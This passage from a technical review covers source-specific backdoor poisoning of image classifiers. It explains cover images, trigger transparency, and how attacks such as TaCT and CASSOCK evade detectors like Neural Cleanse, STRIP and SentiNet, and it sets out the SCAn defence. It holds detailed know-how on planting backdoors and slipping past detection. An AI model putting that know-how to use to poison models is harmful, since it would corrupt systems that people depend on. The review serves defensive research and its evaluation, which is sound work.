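The remedy is to add cover images. Suppose that these are yield signs that carry the trigger and keep the label "yield". In the model, a single push $b$ now has to serve two purposes. For one triggered stop sign and one triggered yield sign, the total loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,6-b}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{\,b-5}\right).$$

The first term falls as $b$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at $b = 5.5$, where it is about 1.95. At that point the yield sign flips and the stop sign doesn't, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. If the push can differ between classes, both terms can be small at once. With a push of 10 on stop signs and 1 on yield signs, the total loss is about 0.04.

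A neural network can produce such a difference with a unit that responds only to a combination. Let $u$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be 1 when the sign looks like a stop sign. A unit with the output

$$\max(0,\; u + v - 1)$$

is active only when both are present. If the trigger alone adds 2 to the target's score and this unit adds another 5, a triggered stop sign receives 7 and every other triggered sign receives 2. The smallest margin is 3, so only the stop sign flips. Yield signs with the trigger can thus protect no-entry signs too, provided that the network learns to discount the trigger in general and doesn't merely memorize an exception for yield signs.

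Several researchers arrived at this remedy in 2019. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors, described "partial" backdoors that work only on some source classes. It reports that one such backdoor worked very well on handwritten digits, but doesn't explain how the experimenters confined it or report its effect on the other digits. A footnote in *STRIP*, another detection paper, says that the attacker must also add cover images, or the trigger will work on any input. Xiang and colleagues proposed the same step as a way to make an attack more "surgical" in the conclusion of their paper.

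*STRIP* also reports a trial on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and horse as the target. Ships and trucks were supposed to keep their correct labels even with the trigger. The trigger caused 98.2% of source images on average to be classified as horses, but also 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The paper treats this as a successful partial backdoor. By the strict definition it is only partly successful, since the trigger also affected classes outside the source set. The paper doesn't give the number of correctly labelled triggered images used in training, so it is unclear whether more would have helped.

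### How few cover images it takes

Tang and colleagues called the combination of mislabelled and cover images the targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. They also measured how the number of cover images affects the result. Mislabelled images of one source class made up 2% of the GTSRB training set, about 800 images, and cover images made up between 0.1% and 1%, or roughly 40 to 400.

| Cover images, share of training set | Triggered source images read as target | Triggered images from other classes misclassified |
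|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.3% | 97.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

Errors outside the source class fell from 12.1% to 4.7%, with nearly all of the improvement reached by 0.6%. The success rate on the source class varied between 96.3% and 98.0% with no clear trend.

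The largest drop comes between using no cover images and the table's first row. Tang and colleagues did not run this exact set-up without cover images, but two of their earlier runs were close, one with fewer mislabelled images of one sign (600) and one with more (1,000). In those runs, by the same rough correction as before, the trigger flipped about 58% and 61% of images from other classes. About 40 cover images therefore seem to have removed most of the spread, even though there were twenty times as many mislabelled images.

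This is also good evidence that the network learned a rule that depends on the class, because a network limited to a fixed push could not have done the same. In the illustrative model, with twenty mislabelled stop signs for each triggered yield sign, the best single value of $b$ would be about 9, and all four kinds of sign would flip. A few cover images can have a large influence because the loss on each one stays high until the network classifies it correctly.

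The rate levels off at 4.7%, but Tang and colleagues describe these images as "misclassified" without saying whether all of them were classified as the target. If the count includes all wrong answers, ordinary mistakes could account for most of it, because the same network got 3.5% of plain signs wrong. The collateral damage rate might then be only about one percentage point. If the count includes only images classified as the target, the full 4.7% is leakage that further cover images did not remove.

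It is also unclear how varied the cover images need to be. For later tests on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues took 400 cover images from just two classes, leaving 39 classes with no triggered examples. They report the success rates of these attacks but not the damage to the other classes, so their results don't show whether cover images from two classes protect the other 39. This matters to an attacker who can't obtain images of every sign.

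Cover images also changed the network's internal signals. In the two-dimensional plots, triggered source images mixed with genuine images of the target class, whereas the two groups were separate without cover images. The trigger alone no longer determined the predicted class, so the signals also had to carry information about the sign. Several detectors of the time relied on the two groups being separate and performed much worse against TaCT.

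### The difficulty lay in confining the flip

In the first GTSRB experiment, 200 images of one sign were enough for a success rate of 99.6%, and no larger or more varied set did better than 99.7%. *L-RED* allows a closer comparison because Xiang and colleagues varied the number of source classes while keeping the total number of poisoned images about the same. Each success rate counts only images from the attack's own source classes.

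| Trigger | Poisoned images | One source class | Three source classes | Nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels | 900 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 135 to 150 | 92.1% | 94.1% | 96.6% |

Concentrating the poison on one class caused no loss with the four-pixel trigger. With the faint pattern, it caused a loss of between four and five points, though the attacker had very few images to work with in that case.

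Confining the flip to the source class also required cover images, which lowered the source success rate on GTSRB from above 99% to about 97%. Across four datasets, including ImageNet photographs and a large collection of faces, TaCT kept accuracy on ordinary images within about four percentage points of a clean network's, and usually within one.

The choice of trigger made a larger difference. Tang and colleagues tried four designs on each dataset, with the same shares of mislabelled and cover images. Three succeeded on 93% to 99% of source images, but the fourth succeeded on only 81% to 85%. They report no separate success rate for that design without cover images, so it may simply be a weak trigger. Placement seems to matter too. In two other sets of tests on CIFAR-10, TaCT's initial success rate was 98% when the trigger had a fixed position and 76% when its position varied, and Tang and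 colleagues attribute the difference to placement.

Some attackers can't supply cover images. *STRIP* gives the example of federated learning, in which many participants train a model together but keep their own data. A participant who holds images of only one class can mislabel them but has no images of other classes to put the trigger on. Later work has tried to reduce the spread by redesigning the trigger. *CASSOCK*, for example, changes the trigger's transparency. The high damage rates in *T-Backdoor* show that confining the trigger to its source class was still a problem in 2026, at least for event cameras.

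## 2018 to 2021: defences that expected a trigger to work on everything

Cover images also hid the backdoor from the detectors of the time, which researchers had designed in 2018 and 2019 mainly for source-agnostic backdoors. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet look for a trigger that changes the answer on almost any image. Activation Clustering looks for poisoned training images whose activations in the network differ from those of the other images. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang and colleagues tested all four against TaCT, their attack with cover images, and then built their own detector.

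The tests on GTSRB used training sets poisoned with 800 mislabelled images from one source class (2%) and 400 cover images from two other classes (1%). They covered 1,376 networks, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers (four designs, each in eight positions). Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering had to identify the infected classes in these networks. STRIP and SentiNet had to separate images with a trigger from clean ones in a set of 4,000 test images, half of which carried a trigger.

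### Three tests for a universal trigger

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model before anyone deploys it, and the user needs only the model and some clean, correctly labelled images. It works by trigger inversion. For each class $t$ in turn, an algorithm searches for a small pattern that would send images of every other class to $t$. The pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the colours replace each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

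$$A(x) = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

and the search minimizes

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(A(x)),\, t\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is large when the model doesn't classify the altered images as $t$. The second penalizes a large pattern, since $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the model classifies more than 99% of the altered images as $t$.

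If a backdoor is source-agnostic, this search can find a small pattern that sends images from any class to the target. In the GTSRB experiment in *Neural Cleanse*, the trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a pattern of size 14.7 in the same place. A pattern that sends images to a class without a backdoor has to overwrite much more of the image. *Neural Cleanse* therefore looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. It takes the distance between the pattern's size and the median size, and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The result is called the anomaly index, and an index above 2 marks the class as infected. If the median size were 90 and the median distance 15 (invented figures), a pattern of size 15 would have an index of $75/22.2 \approx 3.4$. All six backdoored models in the paper scored above 3, and their six clean counterparts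 scored below 2.

If the square flips only stop signs, a pattern that includes the square still has to flip the other 41 classes with little help from the backdoor, so it ends up about as large as it would in a clean model. On the TaCT networks, Neural Cleanse at its usual threshold could barely distinguish infected target classes from uninfected classes. It flagged 89 of the 1,376 infected target classes (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 uninfected classes (5.4%).

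Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on five models whose triggers flipped different shares of all images. The recovered pattern shrank as the share grew, and it became a clear outlier at about 50%. The box that they had planted on one class without cover images flipped 54.6%, so it would fall just above that threshold. Their success rates did not show whether cover images from two classes also keep the trigger from working on the other 39. The failure of Neural Cleanse suggests that they mostly do, because it would probably have detected a trigger that still flipped half of all signs.

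The Neural Cleanse paper had already acknowledged that a "partial" backdoor would be hard to detect with its standard search, and it proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately.

STRIP works while the model is in use and judges one incoming image at a time. It blends the image with $N$ clean images chosen at random and runs all the blended copies through the model. A stop sign blended with a yield sign and then with a no-entry sign should confuse a model in different ways. If a universal trigger is present, however, it survives the blending, and the model confidently reports the target class for every copy. *STRIP* measures this with the average entropy

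$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for copy $n$. A copy with 99% on one class and 1% on another contributes 0.08 bits, and a copy split evenly between two classes contributes 1 bit. The paper describes $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes across copies. Strictly, the formula averages how unsure the model is about each copy, and a model that was confident of a different class every time would also score low. In practice blending usually leaves the model unsure, so the two go together.

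The user sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. On GTSRB, with 100 blended copies per image, the threshold was 0.081, while clean images averaged 0.53. All 2,000 images with a source-agnostic trigger fell below it. In a further test, ten copies were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

Blending weakens the combination of trigger and source-class features that activates a source-to-target backdoor. The earlier illustrative model had a unit with output $\max(0,\, u+v-1)$, where $u$ stands for the trigger and $v$ for the features of a stop sign. If blending with a yield sign halves both, the output is $\max(0,\, 0.5+0.5-1) = 0$. A unit that responded to the trigger alone would still be half active. Blending with another stop sign leaves $v$ at 1 and the output at 0.5, so some of the backdoor's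 effect survives. With 43 classes, however, a random draw gives another stop sign only about once in 43 tries. Tang and colleagues gave STRIP this advantage by blending only with images of the source class, although a real defender wouldn't know which class that was. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images, STRIP still flagged 54.2% of clean ones.

The trial in *STRIP* with seven source classes out of ten was a much easier case, because most random draws came from a source class. The entropies of clean and triggered images looked different in that trial. The paper still concludes that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers, because someone using the defence has no triggered images to compare with.

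Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, proposed cutting the suspicious part out of an incoming image and testing it on other images. The method has three stages:

1. Compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the model's answer. Subtract the regions that also support other plausible classes, so that the remainder is more likely to be a trigger than part of the object.
2. Paste this region onto a set of clean images and count how many now get the same answer as the incoming image. Then fill the region with random noise, paste it again and record the model's average confidence. The noise test matters because a large patch can change an answer merely by covering the object.
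3. Compare both numbers with those for clean images. A trigger changes many answers, while noise of the same size leaves the model confident.

If a sticker works only on stop signs, the count in the second stage is low. With test images spread evenly over 43 classes, the sticker would yield the target class only for stop signs and for images already in that class, which is 2 in 43, or about 5%. Tang and colleagues made SentiNet's task easier by giving it the exact trigger as the cut-out region, but its results for triggered images still overlapped with those for clean images.

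In its own paper, SentiNet did worst on one of the stop-sign detectors that Gu and colleagues built in 2017. Of 145 stop signs with the flower sticker, 134 fooled the detector, and SentiNet caught 114 of those, or 85%. It also raised false alarms on 13.1% of plain stop signs. On a backdoored face-recognition network, it caught 99.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Chou and colleagues blame the weaker result on coarser heat maps.

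The 85% does not supply the missing evidence that the 2017 sticker worked on other kinds of sign, because that sign detector had only three classes. Even a sticker that changed only the classification of stop signs would give the target class on two thirds of an evenly drawn test set, which may well be enough for SentiNet to detect it.

### A test for a separate cluster

Activation Clustering examines the training data, so it requires access to that data. The defender trains a network on the suspect images and records the activations of its last hidden layer for each one. For each label, the method reduces these activations to ten numbers per image and splits the images into two clusters. If a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold the genuine images and the other the poisoned ones. The clusters in a clean class tend to be similar in size and poorly separated.

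Activation clustering requires the network to represent poisoned and genuine images differently even though it gives them the same label, but it does not require a universal trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* reports a test on US road signs in which a sticker turned stop signs into speed limits. The method identified the poisoned images with 100% accuracy, whether they made up 15% or 33% of the poisoned class. The backdoor had a single source class, but the attack used no cover images to confine it to that class.

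According to the paper, this should happen because a network recognizes a poisoned image by the trigger together with features of the source class, which should keep the image's signals near those of genuine source images. By that reasoning, cover images should make detection easier, because they force the network to use features of the source class. Tang and colleagues found the opposite: with cover images, the poisoned images mixed with genuine members of the target class.

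Their explanation is that the trigger no longer dominates the network's signals, but this doesn't quite explain why the signals should move towards the target. A network trained without cover images may carry a strong "trigger present" signal to its last hidden layer, which marks out the poisoned images. A network trained with cover images can't use that signal directly, because it would misclassify the cover images. It has to combine information about the trigger and the sign in earlier layers, and may pass on little more than the result.

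The test against TaCT may have understated how well Activation Clustering works. Tang and colleagues judged each class by its silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The original paper preferred a slower check, in which the engineer retrains the network without one cluster and sees how the new network labels the images left out. But that check starts with the same two clusters, so it can't do much if each mixes genuine and poisoned images.

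### How much detection got worse

A detector with an adjustable threshold can catch any share of attacks if its user tolerates enough false alarms. A fair comparison therefore fixes the share of attacks caught and compares false-positive rates, here the share of clean classes or clean images that each detector flags. These are the rates at a threshold that catches 95% of attacks. Tang and colleagues designed the SCAn detector in response.

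| Detector | What it judges | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | classes | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | classes | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | images | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | images | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn, offline | classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
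| SCAn, online | images | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse did no better against TaCT than random flagging at a 95% rate, which would catch 95% of attacks but also flag 95% of clean data. The other three defences could still partly tell attacks from clean data, but a detector that rejects three quarters of ordinary signs is unusable with a sign classifier.

STRIP and Activation Clustering did much better on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's improvement to the number of classes, since one random blend in ten now uses the source class. The advantage shrinks at a 99% detection rate, where STRIP's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rises to 71.8% and Activation Clustering's to 47.8%.

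Other defences of the period performed little better. ABS, which looks for single neurons that can switch the model's output to a target class, had a false-positive rate of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same 95% detection rate. Tang and colleagues also tried two methods meant to repair a backdoored model. One lowered the attack's success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other from 98% to 92%.

### SCAn: looking for two groups in one class

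The poisoned images overlapped with genuine ones in a two-dimensional plot, but they still differed in the network's last hidden layer, which has hundreds of dimensions. SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) finds this difference by using the other classes as a baseline.

Tang and colleagues write the signals $r$ that the network produces for an image of class $t$ as a sum,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon.$$

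The class part $\mu_t$ is the same for every image of the class. The variation part $\varepsilon$ covers differences such as lighting and viewing angle. The important assumption is that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class, because light and angle alter a stop sign in much the same way as a yield sign. A defender can therefore learn the normal variation from clean images of all classes and apply it to a class that may be poisoned.

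If a target class contains both genuine speed limits and stop signs with stickers, its images have two class parts, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. SCAn tests for this as follows:

1. Run a small set of clean images through the network and estimate $S_\varepsilon$, the covariance matrix of the variation. It records how much the signals normally vary in each direction.
2. Take all training images with a given label and assign them at random to two groups. Estimate the centre of each group, find the direction $S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ that best separates them, and reassign the images accordingly. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
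3. Compare how well one group and two groups explain the data.

The comparison is a likelihood-ratio test. Let $R_t$ be the signals of all images labelled $t$, $H_0$ the hypothesis that they form one group and $H_1$ the hypothesis that they form two. Then

$$J_t = 2\ln\frac{P(R_t \mid H_1)}{P(R_t \mid H_0)} = \sum_{r \in R_t}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top} S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\top} S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],$$

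where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. Each bracket shows how much closer an image lies to the centre of its own group than to the centre of the whole class, measured in units of normal variation.

Those units explain why SCAn succeeds where ordinary clustering fails. Suppose each image had just one number as its signal, with $n_1$ images in one group and $n_2$ in the other. If the centres are simple averages, the formula reduces to

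$$J_t = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{S_\varepsilon}.$$

With 90 genuine images, 10 poisoned ones and a gap of 2 between their centres, $J_t$ is 9 if normal images have a variance of 4 in the direction of the gap, and 144 if the variance is 0.25. A plot of the directions with the most variation can easily miss a small gap in a direction where images of one class hardly differ.

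Two groups always fit at least as well as one, even in a clean class, so a positive $J_t$ alone does not show that a class is poisoned. SCAn rescales $J_t$ and compares it with the median across all classes, much as Neural Cleanse compares pattern sizes. It flags a class whose final score exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

On GTSRB, SCAn's false-positive rate was 0.15% at a 95% detection rate and 0.19% at 99.5%. SCAn also worked on ImageNet photographs and a large face collection with all four trigger designs, and the infected class scored orders of magnitude above the others. Some clean classes scored higher than usual. In the face collection, these were people with both baby and adult photographs, which naturally form two groups, but their scores stayed well below those of infected classes.

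An attacker who knows about SCAn could look for a trigger that lowers its score. Tang and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly poisoning the data, retraining the network, running SCAn and adjusting the trigger. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. They tested only one search method on one dataset, so a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

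### Where SCAn cannot help

The clean images are the easier requirement to meet. Most tests used 10% of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough on GTSRB, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

SCAn also needs the poisoned images, because without them there is no second group to find. A customer who bought a finished model doesn't have them, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *NTD*, call access to such data a strong assumption that competing defences avoid. SCAn can run online, adding images to its groups as they arrive, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognize the next one. That delay may be tolerable for a service that classifies millions of pictures, but SCAn would be little use to a car approaching its first altered stop sign.

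The comparison with the median fails if the attacker targets many classes at once. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes on GTSRB once there were eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. With 18%, it could handle 21 targeted classes out of 43. If more than half of the classes are targeted, the median class is itself infected and no longer provides a standard for comparison. But targeting that many classes on ImageNet also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

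Li and colleagues propose a detector for customers without training data. When the suspect model assigns an image to a class, an independently trained network checks whether the image resembles a few genuine pictures of that class. A stop sign with a sticker doesn't resemble a speed limit sign to a network without the backdoor, so it doesn't matter whether the sticker would also work on a yield sign. In a traffic-sign test, the method missed 5% of triggered images and rejected 5% of clean ones, which is still a lot of false alarms for a car.

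### Neural Cleanse as a baseline in 2026

Neural Cleanse is the clearest case of an early detector that researchers still use to test new attacks. Jin and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments on a hidden backdoor that becomes active when a user fine-tunes the model. They kept the search for a small mask for each class and the comparison with the median, and added a penalty that favours smooth masks over scattered pixels. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) also tests Neural Cleanse, and reports that it failed to find the backdoor whichever class the attacker targeted.

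Escaping Neural Cleanse is weak evidence of stealth, even for a source-agnostic attack. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on the kind of backdoor it was designed for, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image, but used larger networks of 19 to 152 layers. It separated the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of eight combinations of network and dataset. In two of the failures, both on GTSRB, it flagged the clean model too. They also proved that it can never flag a model with only two classes, because both pattern sizes are then equally far from the median and the anomaly index is always $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$. Even so, they rated it the most robust of the three model-inspection methods they examined.

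The result means even less for a new source-to-target attack, because evading the standard version of Neural Cleanse only confirms a limitation that the method's designers described in 2019.

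## 2022 to 2025: what confining the flip costs the attacker

On traffic signs, the cover images in TaCT lowered the attack's success rate by two or three points. Later experiments found much larger drops in some settings. The most systematic measurements come from *CASSOCK*, which compares a standard source-specific attack with three variants. The standard attack puts the same small square on the mislabelled images and the cover images, a combination that *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) calls a mixed-label attack. Each pair of figures below gives the attack success rate, then the collateral damage rate, both averaged over six runs with randomly chosen pairs of classes.

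| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.2%, 5.6% | 92.8%, 13.7% | 93.4%, 15.1% |
| Trigger of varying transparency | 99.1%, 0.7% | 95.3%, 1.5% | 95.9%, 2.3% |
| Trigger made from target features | 96.4%, 3.8% | 93.5%, 2.7% | 94.6%, 3.5% |
| Both ideas combined | 97.3%, 2.1% | 96.3%, 1.7% | 96.2%, 1.9% |

In the first variant, the trigger is faint on the mislabelled training images and opaque on the cover images. The attacker later uses the opaque version, which is more than strong enough to flip source images and which the network has been trained to ignore on images from other classes. The second variant builds the trigger from features of the target class, so triggered images stand out less among genuine images of that class.

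The combined variant improved both rates on all three datasets, so the standard attack's trigger design caused much of its collateral damage. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within half a percentage point of a clean network's 96.1%.

However, varying the transparency may let a faded trigger flip classes other than the source class. The cover images only train the network to ignore an opaque trigger, and a faded sticker on a yield sign would look more like the mislabelled training images.

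### What the defences caught

*CASSOCK* also tests three defences. The first is a version of Neural Cleanse that searches one pair of classes at a time. The second is SCAn, which looks for two groups of images within one class. The third, Februus, removes the region of each incoming image that most influenced the network's prediction and fills the gap with generated content. The results on GTSRB follow.

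| Defence | Standard attack | Varying transparency | Target features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse by pairs, models detected | 46% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, poisoned datasets detected | 61% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Februus, triggered images repaired | 57.2% | 25.2% | 12.6% | 4.2% |

The detection rates come without false-alarm rates, so they don't show how useful either detector would be in practice.

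SCAn's 61% is surprisingly low for a method that could catch 95% of TaCT's infected classes while flagging 0.15% of clean ones. The number of poisoned images probably explains much of the difference. *CASSOCK* mislabels 5% of the source class. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, so this is about 46 of the 912 images in an average class. *Demon in the Variant* used 800 poisoned images. The simplified version of SCAn's score is proportional to $n_1 n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of genuine and poisoned images in the target class. With 912 genuine images, this factor is about 426 for 800 poisoned images and about 44 for 46. If the two groups are equally far apart in both cases, the smaller attack gets a score about ten times lower.

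The zeros in the last two columns apply only to attackers who control training, because both variants that use target features add a term to the loss function. The victim of such an attacker doesn't have the data that SCAn examines. An attacker who only contributes data could use the transparency variant, which confined the trigger almost as well as the combined variant, but SCAn still detected it in 31% of cases.

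### Why the standard attack spread further than TaCT

The standard attack in *CASSOCK* uses the same method as TaCT, but it caused the model to classify 15.1% of triggered signs from non-source classes as the target. TaCT's lowest figure was 4.7%, which may include ordinary mistakes, so the real difference may be larger.

TaCT used about 17 times as many mislabelled images, which should have made its spread worse. In *CASSOCK*'s tests on CIFAR-10, raising the poisoned share of the source class from 10% to 60% increased both the success rate and the collateral damage.

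The network is also an unlikely explanation. *CASSOCK* used the 20-layer ResNet20, while TaCT attacked a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, *CASSOCK* found slightly higher success and lower collateral damage with a 50-layer network than with a small one. If depth has the same effect on traffic signs, the backdoor should have spread less to other classes in ResNet20 than in TaCT's shallower network.

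The two experiments may agree quite well when compared by number of cover images instead of poisoning rate. *CASSOCK* describes its transparency variant as using equal numbers of mislabelled and cover images. If the standard attack did the same, it had about 46 cover images for an average sign. With about 40 cover images, TaCT caused 12.1% of triggered images from other classes to be misclassified, and it needed around 240 to bring that below 5%.

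This depends on how one reads the set-up. *CASSOCK* also reports selecting 5% of samples from the source and non-source classes. If that means 5% of every other class, there were nearly 1,900 cover images, and their number can't explain the wider spread. Differences in the trigger or in the chosen pairs of signs would then be more likely causes.

### When more cover images lower success

Adding cover images also has a drawback, which *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* measures in a face-recognition test with 60 people. The attacker wanted the model to identify one person, when wearing sunglasses, as someone else. The training set contained 50 poisoned images of the source person and a varying number of correctly labelled pictures of other people in sunglasses.

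| Cover images | Source person read as target | Other people read as target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 0.6% |

Increasing the number of cover images from 10 to 50 reduced the collateral damage by 1.1 points and the success rate by 21.4 points. The success rates are rough because the test set has only about 20 photographs per person, but they fall with each increase. In *CASSOCK*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, increasing the share of cover images also lowered both the collateral damage and the success rate.

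TaCT showed no such fall on traffic signs. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a picture $x$ contains the trigger, and let $p_s(x)$ be how common such a picture is among images of the source class and $p_o(x)$ how common it is among the cover images. If the attacker supplies $N_m$ mislabelled images and $N_c$ cover images, a network that fits the training data well should give the target class odds of

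$$\frac{N_m\,p_s(x)}{N_c\,p_o(x)}.$$

Suppose a photograph of the source person looks three times more typical of somebody else, so that $p_s/p_o = 1/3$. With 50 mislabelled images and 10 cover images, the odds for the target label are 5 to 3 and the photograph flips. With 50 of each, the odds are 1 to 3 and it keeps its correct label. The same would happen to a photograph of somebody else with the same ratio. Extra cover images therefore prevent flips for the source person as well as for other people.

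A stop sign rarely looks like any other sign, so $p_s/p_o$ is nearly always very large and the number of cover images hardly affects it. How hard it is to confine the flip should then depend mostly on how easily the network can recognize the source class. Real networks also memorize individual pictures, especially when there are so few, so the formula can only indicate the direction of the effect.

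Confining the flip reduced the attack's success even more in another face test in *CASSOCK*. With a collateral damage rate of 0%, the standard attack flipped only 48.7% of pictures of the source person in sunglasses, while the transparency variant flipped 86.1%. *CASSOCK* suggests that face recognition is too complex for the standard attack to learn opposite responses to the same glasses. Lack of data may matter as much. The collection has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, an average of just over two each, and the attack uses 5% of the source person's pictures, so even someone with 100 photographs would supply only five.

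For event cameras, *T-Backdoor* reports a third trigger with a success rate of 84% and a collateral damage rate of 28%, and concludes that the training method needs further changes. In these tests, accuracy on plain images was 67% to 68% overall but only 50% to 54% for the three source classes. Confining the flip may have lowered accuracy on the source classes, or those classes may already have been hard to recognize. Measuring a clean network's accuracy on the same three classes would help distinguish between these explanations.

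### Confining a trigger to part of one class

An attacker can also confine each trigger to part of the source class. In *LOTUS*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues divided one source class into four groups of similar-looking images and gave each group its own trigger, intended to work only on that group. By analogy, one sticker might work only on stop signs in shade and another only on stop signs in full sun. The attacker in this study controls training.

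Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary poisoning, which adds each group's matching trigger to its images and mislabels them, doesn't achieve this. They compared it with two stricter training methods on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the Neural Cleanse anomaly index, where a value above 2 indicates an infected model.

| Training images | Matching trigger | One wrong trigger | Several triggers together | Anomaly index |
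|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images only | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 5.3 |
| Also wrong triggers with correct labels | 94.2% | 19.0% | 73.9% | 2.2 |
| Also pairs of triggers with correct labels | 91.4% | 14.2% | 0.02% | 1.2 |

When trained with mislabelled images alone, the network almost completely failed to distinguish the groups, which repeats the 2019 finding inside a single class. Adding correctly labelled examples largely corrected this, but it didn't train the network to handle two triggers on one image, so Cheng and colleagues had to add examples of that too.

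Each added restriction also lowered the success rate of the matching trigger, for a total drop of 7.4 points. This shows the effect of the restrictions more clearly than most measurements do, because the dataset, network and groups stayed the same.

When Cheng and colleagues put the triggers on images from outside the source class, the model still classified between 11% and 20% of them as the target class, depending on the dataset. These rates are higher than TaCT's, even though the attacker controlled training and included correctly labelled triggered images of other classes. Separating the four groups was a harder task than TaCT's, so the comparison doesn't show that controlling training is useless for confining the flip.

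In return, the attacker got a backdoor that was harder to remove. Cheng and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on clean data, using 5% of the original training set. The LOTUS backdoor's success rate fell from 93.8% to 46.9%, while seven other attacks, which began at 98.6% or more, all fell below 23%. A backdoor seems harder to remove when the network responds to the trigger combined with features of the object than when it responds mainly to the trigger.

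### Is a rule that depends on the class harder to learn?

A source-to-target network must recognize both the trigger and the object, whereas a source-agnostic one needs to recognize only the trigger. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, using one trigger for every class but varying the number of targets. On CIFAR-10, the attack is source-agnostic with one target and all-to-all with ten. For numbers in between, the attacker divides the classes into groups and gives each group its own target.

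When the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training set, the success rate was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker had only 100 poisoned ones, and the number per target fell from 100 to about ten as the number of targets rose from one to ten. The lower success rate may therefore reflect fewer examples per target, rather than class-dependent rules being harder to learn.

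Poisoning more of the training data removed most of the difference. In the version published in 2026, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 97.4% with one target, 89.2% with two and 86.7% with ten, all at a poisoning rate of 5%. Most of the loss came with the second target, when the network had to start taking the object into account. Ordinary recognition errors probably explain much of it. A clean network classified 91.7% of plain images correctly, and an attack that depends on recognizing the class first can't be expected to do much better.

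The training curves suggest that the rule is also harder to learn. With one target, the error on poisoned images dropped rapidly in the first rounds of training, but with ten it stayed above the error on clean images. This helped the attacker against a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images that a network learns suspiciously fast. The defence cut the attack's success rate to 2.0% with one target but only to 79.0% with ten.

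An attacker with a single pair of classes has an easier task. The network only has to tell the source class from the rest, rather than tell all ten classes apart. All the mislabelled images have the same target label, so adding classes to the dataset doesn't split them into smaller groups. In *L-RED*, a faint pattern flipped 92.1% of one class with at most 150 poisoned images and no cover images, which shows that a small number of poisoned images can be enough for a single flip.

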